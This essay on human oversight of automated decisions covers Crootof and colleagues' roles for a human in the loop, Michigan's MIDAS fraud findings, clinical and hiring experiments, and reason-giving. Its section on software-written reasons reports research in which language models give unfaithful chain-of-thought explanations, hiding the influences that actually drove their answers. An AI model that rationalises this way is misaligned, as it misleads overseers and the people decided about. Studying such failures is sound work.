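The caseworker is most naturally a final decision-maker, and the safety driver in a self-driving test car resembles a system operator. A supply-chain input might be a contract worker who checks flags for the company that sells the agency its software. This worker could look for the same errors as the caseworker, and so have the same corrective role on the list of nine. But the contractor could not change the agency's procedures, and a claimant with a complaint would not know the contractor existed. Crootof and her co-authors have no category for this difference, and they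 explicitly set aside questions about who the human is and what training they need.

Goldenfein also objects that research combining regulation with human factors engineering (the study of how people work with machines) ignores context and treats all oversight as equivalent. The objection is only partly fair to *Humans in the Loop*, which is research of this kind, because Crootof and colleagues insist that the importance of each role varies. In their examples, dignity matters little when an automated defence system shoots down a missile but a great deal when a court sentences someone to prison. The objection is stronger against the list on its own, because a regulator could assign a role from it without asking who will employ the reviewer.

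### Lists from 2025 and 2026

Several newer lists focus on reducing risk. *Keeping an Eye on AI* describes three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to be effective. In handover, a human takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence, which is close to the resilience role. In error detection, a human identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them, which is a corrective role. In synergy, the human overrides bad outputs and leaves good ones alone well enough that human and machine together do better than either would separately.

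Synergy has no counterpart among the nine roles, and it is a useful addition because it counts the harm a reviewer does. Imagine that the caseworker dismisses fifty false flags in a month, along with sixty that were correct. She has detected plenty of errors, but the agency now makes more wrong decisions than it would have made without her. (Whether this is worse overall depends on how the agency weighs a false demand against a missed debt.)

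The EDPS defines "meaningful" oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of a system's decisions. Suppose the caseworker hears a claimant out and then confirms a demand that was already correct. The claimant may consider her involvement meaningful, but it does not meet this definition unless "quality" includes how the agency treats people.

*The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide to using AI agents in small and medium-sized companies, has a broader list of eight human responsibilities. People set goals, judge context, weigh the values at stake, approve results, handle exceptions, look after relationships, bear liability and keep improving the process. In the guide, a clerk is expected to become a "process reviewer" who deals with exceptions, quality, approval and feedback. The guide also warns companies not to use employees as "liability buffers" for badly designed systems.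 Crootof and her co-authors count this use of people as a form of the accountability role, because they want to describe what humans are in the loop for, including when they should not be.

Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, offer a method rather than a fixed list. It is meant for requirements engineers, who specify what software must do before anyone builds it. They compare patterns in how the system behaves with the roles of the people around it, such as operators or auditors, to find "responsibility gaps", where nobody can properly answer for an outcome. They then write an oversight requirement to close each gap. In a user study, experts rated the resulting documents higher on average than those from a standard method on six of seven quality measures. This is early evidence, because most of the participants were students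 and nobody has tried the method on a real industrial project. Crootof and her co-authors apply their own approach to two case studies but do not test whether other people can use it.

### What makes a list good

A list of roles could be exhaustive, covering everything a human contributes. It could be exclusive, placing each contribution under only one heading. It could also help someone design or evaluate a decision system.

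A list of roles is exclusive if no single piece of work fits two headings. One person can still have several roles. Baum and Laux, for instance, allow the same person to be both a gate and an overseer, and hold that the two roles remain distinct. On the list of nine, a single piece of work often fits two headings. When the caseworker explains a debt over the telephone, she is both giving reasons and helping the claimant deal with the system. Crootof and colleagues accept this overlap, and call the interface role an edge case because the human may only appear to be in the loop.

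| List | Exhaustive? | Exclusive? | Useful for design? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine roles | No, though it covers the widest range of motives | No | Yes, as a checklist of what a change would add or remove |
| Two functions: catching misbehaviour and bearing the consequences | No, because it omits reasons and dignity | Mostly | Only for a first sketch |
| Three legal forms | No, because it sorts working arrangements, not contributions | Probably, for any one job | Yes, for contracts and lines of responsibility |
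| Handover, error detection and synergy | Only for reducing risk | No, because synergy includes detecting errors | Yes, because an organisation can measure all three |
| Eight responsibilities | No, because it omits giving reasons | No, because approval involves judgement | Yes, for dividing work between staff and software |

None of the lists is exhaustive. The nine roles omit goal-setting. They also omit supplying training data, which Mitchell and colleagues include among the things users of AI agents may provide. If the agency retrains its software on the caseworker's dismissals, she is contributing to thousands of later decisions. The role of supplying training data is missing because Crootof and her co-authors define a human in the loop by a single decision. A shorter list can look more complete if its headings are vague. "Identifying misbehaviour" could cover bias, rudeness and unexplained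 decisions, but a designer would learn very little from a heading that broad.

The overlaps would be a serious problem for a researcher counting how many reviewers in a country are correctors and how many are stand-ins, since two researchers could classify the same caseworker differently. They matter much less to an agency going through the list before it changes a procedure, because if it counts a caseworker's telephone calls under two headings, at worst it will consider them twice.

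A heading helps a designer if it says what to provide. A caseworker needs the power to change the result if she is there to correct errors, and needs to know how the software reached it if she is there to explain decisions. "Warm body" doesn't tell the designer what to provide, but it is useful earlier, when the agency is deciding whether to keep the post. If the real aim is to protect caseworkers' jobs, the agency can discuss that openly and compare keeping the signature with moving the caseworkers to the telephone line.

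## Correcting errors, unusual cases and bias

Crootof and colleagues call the corrective role perhaps the most straightforward reason to have a human in the loop. It is also the easiest to test, because researchers can count the wrong decisions made with and without a human reviewer.

### Three kinds of correction

Error correction applies when the machine's output is factually wrong. For example, a benefits program flags a claimant for fraud because it matched her to the wages of someone with the same name, and the caseworker notices that the dates of birth differ.

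In situational correction, a human corrects an output that would be right for most people with the same data but is wrong for this person. For example, a program that estimates surgical risk may assume that the surgeon can give a blood transfusion. But a Jehovah's Witness may refuse transfusions on moral grounds, and a remote clinic may have no blood. A physician who knows this can adjust the estimate or change the treatment.

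In bias correction, a human corrects output that reflects a bias society rejects, even though the output may be statistically accurate given the data. Crootof and colleagues give the example of face recognition, which makes more mistakes with Black women than with White men. They suggest that concern about unequal treatment may have led lawmakers in the EU and Colorado to require a human to verify the identifications.

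This example fits the definition poorly, because a false match is an inaccuracy. An officer who compares two photographs and sees two different women has corrected an error, whatever caused it. She could do this all year without learning that the program makes more false matches for Black women, because finding that out requires comparing the rates for different groups. A clearer case is a hiring program that ranks men higher because men scored better in its training data. Each of its predictions may be as accurate as the data allow, and the reviewer has to reject the standard behind them.

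Reviewers therefore need different things for each kind of correction. The caseworker needs the right facts, and the physician needs to know something about the patient that nobody entered into the program. A reviewer correcting bias needs figures for whole groups and permission to depart from a prediction that may be accurate.

Which kind of correction a reviewer is making depends on the standard used to judge the system. When the caseworker drops the fruit picker's flag, she is making a situational correction if averaging earnings over the year is a good rule with rare exceptions, but correcting an error if averaging regularly gives the wrong monthly income. Crootof and colleagues also warn that if reviewers adjust every case to its circumstances, the system no longer treats like cases alike, takes longer, and picks up the reviewers' own mistakes.

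### When a reviewer reduces errors

Whether a reviewer removes more errors than she adds depends on three numbers:

- *e* is the share of the machine's outputs that are wrong.
- *d* is the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer catches and puts right.
- *f* is the share of the machine's correct outputs that she wrongly overturns.

Out of all decisions, she removes a share *e·d* of errors and adds a share (1 − *e*)·*f*. The error rate after review is *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*, which is lower than *e* only if

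*e·d* > (1 − *e*)·*f*

Suppose a reviewer catches half of the machine's errors and overturns 3% of its correct outputs. The table shows her results over 10,000 decisions, first with a fairly accurate machine and then with a poor one.

| | Machine wrong in 5% of cases | Machine wrong in 30% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 500 | 3,000 |
| Errors she catches | 250 | 1,500 |
| Correct outputs she overturns | 285 | 210 |
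| Errors after review | 535 | 1,710 |

The same person, working equally well, makes the first system slightly worse and removes more than 40% of the errors in the second. The first system produces nineteen correct outputs for every wrong one, so even a small rate of false corrections can introduce more errors than she fixes. She breaks even when *e* equals *f*/(*d* + *f*), about 5.7% in her case.

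In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, a review of the psychological evidence, describes a hypothetical hospital program called DocBot that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly, while the hospital's doctors diagnose 80% correctly. Suppose each diagnosis is a yes or no, and a doctor always replaces DocBot's answer with her own independent one. Among 10,000 patients, she corrects 800 of DocBot's 1,000 errors but overturns 1,800 of its correct diagnoses, so the errors double to 2,000. A less accurate doctor can still improve on DocBot by overriding it selectively. If she corrects half of its errors, she must overturn fewer than one in eighteen of its correct diagnoses to reduce the total.

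The formula assumes that each decision has only two possible answers, so overturning a wrong one always produces the right one. With more options, a reviewer can replace one mistake with another, so *d* should count only the errors she corrects. The formula also assumes that she sees every decision. The caseworker sees only flags, so for her *e* is the share of flags that are false.

A less safe assumption is that *d* and *f* stay the same when the machine improves. In-Mind reports that people find it harder to tell accurate outputs from inaccurate ones as AI systems become more advanced. If the reviewer in the table caught only 20% of a better machine's errors, she would break even at a machine error rate of 13% instead of 5.7%. An organisation that upgrades its software but keeps the old review procedure may therefore turn a useful reviewer into a harmful one.

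An agency also can't raise *d* just by telling its staff to be more suspicious. Crootof and colleagues point out that the rates of different mistakes are linked, so a test that finds more cancers in photographs of skin will typically also label more harmless spots as cancer. A suspicious reviewer likewise catches more errors but overturns more correct outputs. Better information, such as weekly wages instead of a quarterly total, can help the caseworker improve one rate without worsening the other.

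The formula also counts all errors equally. If each machine error costs *a* and each false correction costs *b*, the reviewer helps when *e·d·a* > (1 − *e*)·*f·b*. At the 5% error rate she removes 250 errors and adds 285, so she is worth having if a machine error costs more than 1.14 times as much as one of hers. A benefits agency that considers a false demand twice as bad as a missed debt should keep her. (Her time has a cost too. At ten minutes a file, 10,000 files take about 1,670 hours, which at the 30% error rate is nearly 80 minutes for each error avoided.)

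### The MABA-MABA trap

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts, writing about air traffic control, listed what humans do well and what machines do well. He put machines ahead at routine, repetitive tasks and humans ahead at improvising. Engineers later called such lists MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Crootof and colleagues use the name for a trap lawmakers fall into. Algorithms handle unusual cases badly and humans handle them well, so lawmakers add a human and expect the system to have the strengths of both.

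They accept that the lists contain some truth. Algorithms are fast and consistent, but they fail when the task differs even slightly from the one they were built for. Humans can make an exception to a rule or notice a relevant fact from outside the data, but they are slow and inconsistent, and they tire easily. Adding these strengths together is a mistake because the human and the algorithm affect each other. A slow human may delay a fast algorithm, or a biased one may undo its consistency. The algorithm may also present cases too quickly, or with too little context, for the human to use any judgement.

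Automation also changes the job from deciding cases to watching for rare mistakes, and people are known to be bad at staying vigilant for long. As the reviewer decides fewer cases herself, her skill at deciding them may fade. In the formula's terms, the lawmaker has assumed that she will catch as many errors as an alert expert working alone and spoil almost no correct decisions. Neither figure can be inferred from a list of human strengths, because both depend on the combination of program, screen, workload and person.

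The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 shows how human improvisation can make an accident worse. The operators' instruments showed an open valve as closed, and none showed whether water covered the reactor core. The operators improvised from this false information and took steps that uncovered the core, so what looks like human error was at least partly a result of poor instruments.

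Combining humans and machines does sometimes work. Crootof and colleagues mention chess, where for some time a human and a program together beat either one playing alone. They object to assuming that a combination will do better.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Crootof and colleagues illustrate the need for error correction with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MIDAS), which the state's unemployment agency used to find and punish fraud from October 2013 to August 2015. They report that 93% of the system's findings were wrong when it worked without human involvement, and 44% were wrong when there was a human reviewer. These figures don't support the conclusion that reviewers roughly halved the error rate.

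The ruling in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how MIDAS worked. When an employer's wage records disagreed with a claim, the program sent the claimant a questionnaire. Anyone who did not answer within 10 or 14 days was found guilty of fraud by default. Claimants who did answer could still be found guilty for choosing certain multiple-choice options, even if they said they had not meant to mislead anyone, because the program could not judge intent. After a finding of fraud, the program demanded the benefits back with a penalty of two to four times the amount, and could seize tax refunds and wages. One claimant owed $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties.

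The 93% comes from an early review. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the state had re-examined 22,427 of 53,633 flagged cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of those it re-examined. The 44% comes from a later review of different cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), published in August, gives final figures for both groups. The agency had reversed 85% of 40,195 findings that the computer had resolved and 44% of 22,589 that an investigator had handled after the computer flagged them. A fairer comparison is therefore 85% against 44%, though it leaves out cases that claimants had appealed.

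The agency did not assign cases to investigators at random, so these may have been stronger cases from the start. The human involvement is also doubtful. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, staff could make findings themselves, but they used the same decision rules as the program, including the default finding against anyone who did not reply. In one plaintiff's case, an agency witness attributed the findings to an examiner, but the file labelled each step "batch", the program's mark for an automatic change, and the steps followed one another within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

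Both percentages also count only the claimants whom the agency penalised, so they leave out any false flags that investigators dismissed. Suppose that both groups had started with 85 false flags in every hundred, and that investigators never dismissed a true one. They would have had to dismiss about 86% of the false flags to bring the share down to 44%. It is hard to believe that investigators applying the program's own rules dismissed so many, and a difference in the cases seems at least as likely to explain the lower share.

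The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency explained that most claimants who won reversals had still received benefits they were not entitled to, but without intending fraud. The agency's interim report on cases with staff involvement, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), traced 72% of the reversals to a single practice. Staff and software had averaged wages over a whole quarter, which made people seem to have worked in weeks when they had not. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. Reviewers who followed the averaging rule would have confirmed the flags.

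The stronger evidence for human correction in Michigan is the review, in which reviewers reversed about 44,000 findings. They worked under a different rule about wages and could look for facts that the first decision had lacked. According to the interim report, 15% of reversals followed from new information that the agency got by contacting the claimant, and another 7.5% from documents that arrived after the first decision. Before MIDAS, consultants had recommended that an examiner check the program's decisions but need a manager's approval to disagree, which would have made it easier to agree with the program than to correct it.

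### Experts who have the machine's answer

Laboratory studies avoid some of these problems because researchers can choose cases with known answers. In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a meta-analysis pooling the results of many experiments on combinations of humans and AI. According to In-Mind's summary of the research, when an AI outperforms people, adding it may slightly improve their decisions, but adding people tends to make the AI's decisions less accurate. These experiments used older systems. The arithmetic of *e*, *d* and *f* suggests that this loss of accuracy would grow as systems improve, unless reviewers improve too.

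An average can still hide cases where review works. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) examines seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis alone, saw an AI's answer, and then gave a final diagnosis. It proves that the final decisions are more accurate than both the human's own decisions and the AI's if and only if two inequalities hold. One can be rearranged into the condition *e·d* > (1 − *e*)·*f*. The other makes the same comparison with the human working alone.

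The published counts are enough to calculate all three numbers for each study. The first four columns of figures in the table show these numbers and the accuracy of the clinicians alone. The last column shows the accuracy of the AI alone and of the final decisions.

| Study | *e* | *d* | *f* | Clinicians alone | AI alone → final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 20% | 66% | 20% | 76% | 80% → 77% |
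| Heart traces (ECG) | 30% | 29% | 17% | 59% | 70% → 66% |
| Endoscopy, risk of bleeding | 17% | 49% | 16% | 73% | 83% → 78% |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 19% | 39% | 10% | 78% | 81% → 80% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 20% | 63% | 10% | 83% | 80% → 84% |
| Spinal X-rays | 22% | 86% | 11% | 79% | 78% → 88% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 27% | 42% | 5% | 77% | 73% → 80% |

Clinicians caught a substantial share of the AI's errors in every study, but in the first four they overturned more correct answers than they caught errors. The knee and colitis studies differ mainly in *f*. The AI was wrong equally often in both, and the clinicians caught about the same share of its errors, but the radiologists looking at knees overturned twice as many of its correct answers.

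The value of *d* depends partly on whether humans and machines make the same mistakes. For two-thirds of the AI's errors on the heart traces, the clinician's own first diagnosis had also been wrong, so a correction was unlikely. On the spinal X-rays, the clinician had also been wrong for only 14 of the AI's 64 errors. A hospital that wants a useful reviewer should therefore look for someone who errs on different cases from the AI, even if another candidate is slightly more accurate overall.

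Campagner and colleagues call the first four results a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, and they warn about users who rely on it too much. Their own counts suggest that relying on it too little was the more common problem. The radiologists looking at knees gave up a correct diagnosis because of wrong advice 21 times, but kept a wrong diagnosis despite correct advice 238 times. In all four studies, the second mistake was at least five times as common as the first.

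Automation bias produces the first mistake. It was most common in the colorectal study, where clinicians abandoned a correct diagnosis in 36% of the cases in which the AI wrongly contradicted them. The clinicians and the AI together still did better than either alone, because the clinicians also accepted the AI's correct advice in 77% of the cases where their own first answer was wrong. The radiologists did so in only 16% of such cases. A hospital that trained its staff only to resist automation bias could lead more doctors to reject correct advice, as the radiologists often did.

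This is evidence that review can work, but it comes from a narrow set of conditions. Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI, and the spinal study was small. Committing to a diagnosis first may also make people reluctant to change it. The benefits caseworker sees the flag before she has formed a view, which could make her more likely to accept it.

### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is easier to see in experiments where the advice is deliberately wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. The researchers chose difficult questions that the AI would get wrong, and participants could always decline to answer. With AI available, almost nobody declined. Participants answered more questions than people without AI and were nearly twice as confident, but they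 were right only about a third as often. It made no difference whether they had asked for the advice or it appeared automatically.

Financial rewards for correct answers and penalties for wrong ones helped somewhat. Participants asked for advice less often, followed it less and declined more often, though they still declined far less often than people without AI.

In the formula's terms, these experiments set *e* at 100%. They show how badly people can do at catching errors, but not how often the same people would have overturned good advice, or whether AI with ordinary accuracy would have helped them. They also reveal a problem that the formula leaves out. A reviewer who says "I don't know" can send a file to someone with more time or better records, but she loses this option if the program's answer convinces her that she knows.

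In-Mind notes that people both over-rely and under-rely on AI. It also cites a more encouraging 2020 study by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova of human decisions made when an algorithm's scores were wrong. Together with the clinical studies, this suggests that people have no single tendency to correct for. Whether an organisation should worry more about over-reliance or under-reliance depends on its reviewers and software, and it can find out by slipping cases with known answers into the queue.

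### Correcting bias

The largest test of bias correction on this pattern is an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) report it in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*. They had described it earlier in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

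First, 528 members of the public played the applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers then trained programs to predict who would do well. The "generic" programs used gender and nationality. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" programs left both out. Each professional chose one applicant from each of twelve pairs, with help from a generic program, a fair one or none. Those who had help learned beforehand whether the program used gender and nationality, and that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

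The professionals were equally likely to follow either program, and their oversight did not prevent the generic one from discriminating. They may not have followed either one often. In an earlier summary, EU Policy Lab (2024), the Joint Research Centre's policy-design team, reported that participants largely ignored the advice. This failure differs from automation bias, since people can ignore most of a program's advice and still fail to single out the discriminatory part.

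The fair program reduced bias against women but not bias by nationality. Germans tended to prefer German applicants, and Italians preferred Italian ones. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants sometimes overrode the fair program to suit their own discriminatory preferences. If a discriminatory choice counts as an error, these participants added to *f*, and a lawmaker who had appointed them to correct bias would have made the system less fair.

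The experiment did not test whether participants would have noticed a hidden bias, because the researchers told them about it. Participants also had a reason to tolerate the bias, because they earned more if the applicant they chose performed well, and the generic programs predicted performance more accurately than the fair ones (about 92% against 85%). Both figures may be too high, because the researchers did not keep back separate test data. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests first when those conflicted with fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

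This makes the result more relevant to real employers, who also reward staff for choosing people who perform well. Telling a recruiter that the software discriminates is not enough if correcting it makes her do worse in her job. In this experiment, removing gender from the program's data helped women more than asking a person to oversee a program that used it. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends combining fairer software with training, guidelines for overriding it and regular monitoring of outcomes. Monitoring seems the most important of these for bias, since only someone who sees all the decisions together can tell whether the overrides reduce discrimination or add to it.

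### Should reviewers commit to following the machine?

Reviewers who cannot tell when to intervene should perhaps stop trying. Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, argues that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones and feel confident about them, so they follow an AI's advice least when they would benefit from it most. Someone who recognises this weakness should commit in advance to defer to the AI, as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast before he heard the Sirens. Himmelreich holds that if decision makers do not bind themselves, others may do it for them. For example, a hospital could take away its doctors' power to override an AI's diagnosis.

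There is some evidence for the premise. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), participants used ChatGPT to solve logic problems from the US law-school admission test. According to PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, they thought they had answered about 17 of 20 correctly, but their average was close to 13. Those who knew more about AI were more confident but judged their own performance less accurately, so training people in AI may not solve the problem. However, this is evidence of general overconfidence. People can overestimate their total score and still know which questions were hard, and Himmelreich's argument depends on them being wrong about which were hard.

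The clinical counts are better evidence for the argument. In five of the seven studies, clinicians whose first diagnosis was wrong rejected the AI's correct advice more often than they accepted it. In the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, however, people followed advice on hard questions when they would have done better to decline. People seem to misjudge what they know, but this does not always lead them to reject the AI's advice.

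Even where the premise holds, deferring does not necessarily reduce errors. A reviewer who always defers has a *d* and an *f* of zero, so the system's error rate is *e*. Always deferring would have reduced errors in four of the seven clinical studies and increased them in three. It would have prevented between five and six errors per hundred diagnoses in the bleeding cases, but added about seven for the colorectal lesions and about ten for the spinal X-rays. A doctor who cannot judge her own cases also cannot tell by introspection whether deferring would reduce her errors. The hospital can find out by comparing her past decisions with the AI's, and a commitment based on that record would be much easier to defend than one based on a general view of human weakness.

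Complete deference would also rule out situational correction. Psychologists call the patient who refuses transfusions a "broken leg" case, after an example from Paul Meehl. A formula may predict well whether a man will go to the cinema, but it should be ignored on the evening he breaks his leg. A narrower commitment would let the doctor override the program only if she could name a relevant fact that was missing from its data. She could then act on the patient's refusal but not on a vague feeling that the estimate was too high. This restriction would probably lower *f* a good deal. It would also stop her from correcting an X-ray reading when she saw a fracture that the program had missed in the same image, so it would suit the spinal clinic badly.

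Whether deferring to a program reduces bias depends on the program. Requiring the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment to follow the fair program would have prevented them from favoring their own nationality, but requiring them to follow the generic one would have applied its bias toward men to every applicant. Someone therefore has to examine a program before anyone commits to it, and keep examining it afterward, because a change in the data can make a good program unreliable.

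Himmelreich limits the conclusion to some situations. A good candidate would be a system with a low, well-measured error rate whose reviewers regularly make its decisions worse. MIDAS would not have been one, because Michigan's agency deferred to it in tens of thousands of cases and later reversed 85% of the findings it reviewed from that group.

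## Giving reasons and respecting the person affected

Suppose the software at the benefits agency is right, and the claimant does owe the money. She may still complain that nobody told her why, or that no person considered her case. A human who gives her the reasons fills the justificatory role, and one who considers her case fills the dignitary role. Neither role requires the human to make decisions more accurate, so the error counts from the clinical studies cannot show whether a reviewer performs them well.

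### The argument for a human who gives reasons

Crootof and colleagues think reasons often help to make a decision legitimate. They make it easier to accept, and they let the person affected tell their own side of the story. A prisoner who knows why the board refused parole can decide whether to live with the refusal or contest it. The case for having a human supply the reasons comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

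1. A decision that seriously affects someone is legitimate only if that person can get adequate reasons for it.
2. The software cannot give adequate reasons.
3. A human can.
4. So the decision system should include a human.

The word "adequate" covers both an explanation, which identifies what produced the decision, and a justification, which shows that the decision was right. In Michigan, the averaging of wages explained many fraud findings but did not justify them. Claimants who knew about the averaging would have known what to challenge. A letter accusing them of misreporting their earnings would have sounded more like a justification but helped them less.

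### Which decisions need reasons

The first premise is too broad. In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, Pasquale (2025) accepts that a driver filmed running a red light doesn't need a full explanation of the ticket. He also doesn't object to software handling fishing licence applications, as long as applicants can appeal to a person without much delay. But he considers such simple, low-stakes cases rare, and thinks most administrative actions need a rationale at the time officials take them.

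Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, is more sceptical, arguing that a state could not function if it had to give reasons for everything. Trial judges rule on objections without explanation, the US Supreme Court declines to hear cases without saying why, and legislatures change people's lives through statutes that contain no adequate justification.

These examples narrow the premise without refuting it. The driver can watch the video and needs no further reason. But a debt letter contains a factual claim about one person, who may be able to disprove it. It seems safer to say that people need reasons when a decision about them rests on facts or judgements they could dispute.

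Huq also argues that automated decisions do have reasons, which people supplied earlier, when they chose the data and set the software's goals. The designer of the rule that flagged the fruit picker, for example, presumably had some reason for spreading earnings over twelve months. But she can't object to the rule unless someone tells her about it.

### Reasons written by software

The second premise comes from Crootof and colleagues, who observed in 2023 that some deep-learning models were too complex for even their designers to explain, and that people might not accept a reason that came from an algorithm. The first point never applied to the agency's matching software, which could easily print the two income figures and the threshold that triggered the flag. For complex models, the premise now needs restating because language models write fluent reasons for almost anything. Pasquale, for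 example, describes a plan by Nevada's unemployment agency to have a Google AI service read hearing transcripts and evidence and draft rulings on benefit appeals.

A more useful question now is whether a model's stated reasons are the ones that produced its answer. Researchers call this faithfulness, and they have mostly studied it in the "chain of thought", the working a model writes out before its answer.

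The early results were poor. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a test in which researchers reordered multiple-choice options to bias GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 towards particular answers. The models often picked the favoured option, even when it was wrong, and wrote detailed arguments for it, but never mentioned the reordering. Their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on one set of tasks. In another case, a model given the hint "4" worked backwards, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because it would lead to 4.

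GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 are long out of date, and newer models do better in some respects. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were substantially more faithful than other models, though the comparison tested only one type of hint. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. It also cites evidence that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

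This is less reassuring for benefits decisions than for mathematics. A model probably has to write out its working to add up a year of irregular wages, but a foreign name can sway it without any written working. The influences a claimant has most reason to fear may therefore be the least likely to appear in the model's reasoning. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) presents a method for finding such influences in hiring, loan and university admission decisions. The method looks for features of an application that change a model's decisions but that its reasoning seldom mentions, and it found some in the hiring task.

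Training helps to explain the mismatch. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that developers judge a chain of thought by the final answer, which a model can reach without following the written steps. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) adds that later training rewards models for reasons that satisfy human evaluators, so they become good at producing them. An agency that trained a model on rulings that had survived appeal would face the same problem, since the model would learn what a successful ruling looks like, whether or not it had decided on the grounds it gave.

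*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) checks explanations on the principle that a good one should predict what happens when someone changes the input. Its automated investigator finds odd behaviour in a model, edits the prompt and collects 30 new responses to each version. One model, Gemma-3-27B, misstated the range of numbers a short piece of code would return in 26 of 30 responses. The parameter names "max" and "min" had misled the model, and when the investigator changed them to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 responses.

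When Karvonen and colleagues ran the investigator on reasoning models, it found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even with the reasoning visible. Three tools that read a model's internal activity did not help another AI predict the effect of an edit. Training was more promising, as models trained on the results of such experiments became better at predicting their own behaviour.

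A benefits agency could use this method. If a drafted refusal cites a late form, staff can run the case again with the form on time and see whether the software still refuses. They can then change the applicant's name to see whether that affects the result. A full investigation cost Karvonen and colleagues roughly one or two dollars in computing fees, which is affordable for disputed cases. The second premise therefore holds in a weaker form. Software can write reasons, but an agency shouldn't assume they are the real reasons for a decision without testing them.

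### Reasons written by people

A caseworker who reads the wage slips and works out the debt herself can give her reasons for it. But if she has to explain a finished decision she was given, she can report the rule the software applied, if she knows it; decide the case again and give her own reasons; or look for a plausible reason for a result she takes as settled, which Crootof and colleagues call post hoc rationalisation. Researchers found the same fault in the language models, and putting a person in the process does not remove it.

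Huq doubts that people have much of an advantage here, because human decisions may be about as opaque as those of machine-learning tools. A defendant without legal training may find the criminal courts as hard to understand as an algorithm. An agency cannot have a judge decide the same case repeatedly, changing only the name on the file, to see whether the name affects the decision.

Nevada's plan could make rationalising routine. The agency hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would review each draft and sign it if he agreed or revise it if he didn't, and the agency would investigate any discrepancy. Agreeing would be less trouble than disagreeing, as with the procedure that consultants recommended in Michigan. Five minutes is also too little time to go back through the evidence in a contested case. Pasquale cites experts who warned that a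 court may be unable to replace the referee's judgement with its own, so a mistake in a signed ruling could be hard to undo.

One remedy is to make the referee check every fact in the draft. Pasquale thinks this is not enough, because officials cannot delegate their duty to consider a case. He cites *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about a development on land that First Nations women regarded as sacred. The law required a minister to consider representations about the site, and the minister relied on a summary. The judges held that assistants could help him gather the facts and arguments, but that he had to know what the representations contained and form his own view of them. On this reasoning, a ruling could be defective even if every sentence in it were accurate, because the person who signed it had not thought about the case.

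Pasquale also argues that an AI cannot stand in for a law clerk because it only predicts the next word. This is a weaker argument, since how a system produces a text doesn't determine whether its reasons are sound. The duty to consider doesn't depend on the technology's limits, but it is hard to enforce because nobody can tell from a signed ruling whether the referee weighed the losing side's arguments. The legal scholar Adam Samaha has discussed "thoughtfulness audits" to check this, but worries about their cost and about how to define a rubber stamp. Nevada could at least record whether the referee opened the evidence and for how long.

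Pasquale accepts that officials can read only so much. In a later Australian case with more than 700 pages of submissions, he would require the minister to consider the core arguments but not every page. Where even that is impossible, he suggests appointing more ministers or letting more officials decide.

Even if all three premises hold for some type of decision, the conclusion does not follow for every case of that type. Many claimants who receive a clear letter with the right figures will have no questions. An agency could have a trained person explain the decision to those who do, and this person would have far more time for each case than someone who had to sign every letter.

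### A spokesperson and a judge

It is less clear how much power this explainer needs. Crootof and colleagues claim that a human in a genuine justificatory role needs insight into the machine's decision but not the ability to change it.

A spokesperson fits their description, and can do the job without any power over the result. Suppose the agency employs one to answer claimants' calls. She can see which records the software compared and which rule it applied, but she cannot cancel a debt. She tells the fruit picker that the software spread her summer earnings over the year. This explanation is true, and the fruit picker can use it in an appeal.

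A judge who gives reasons for a sentence, by contrast, vouches for it as well as explaining it. While writing, the judge may discover that the reasons do not support the sentence, and can then change it. The spokesperson may also realise, halfway through the call, that the averaging rule makes no sense for seasonal work. But she can only defend a decision she thinks is wrong, or admit that it is wrong while the agency goes on collecting the money, and neither response would justify the debt.

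Crootof and her co-authors are therefore right about explanation but not about justification. The minister in *Tickner* could hardly have formed his own view if someone else had already decided the outcome. A spokesperson with no power over the decision can still be useful, but claimants need to know that she is only reporting it. She also needs a way to pass a bad case to someone who can reopen it, because otherwise her insight won't help the caller.

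### Trust in a process with a human in it

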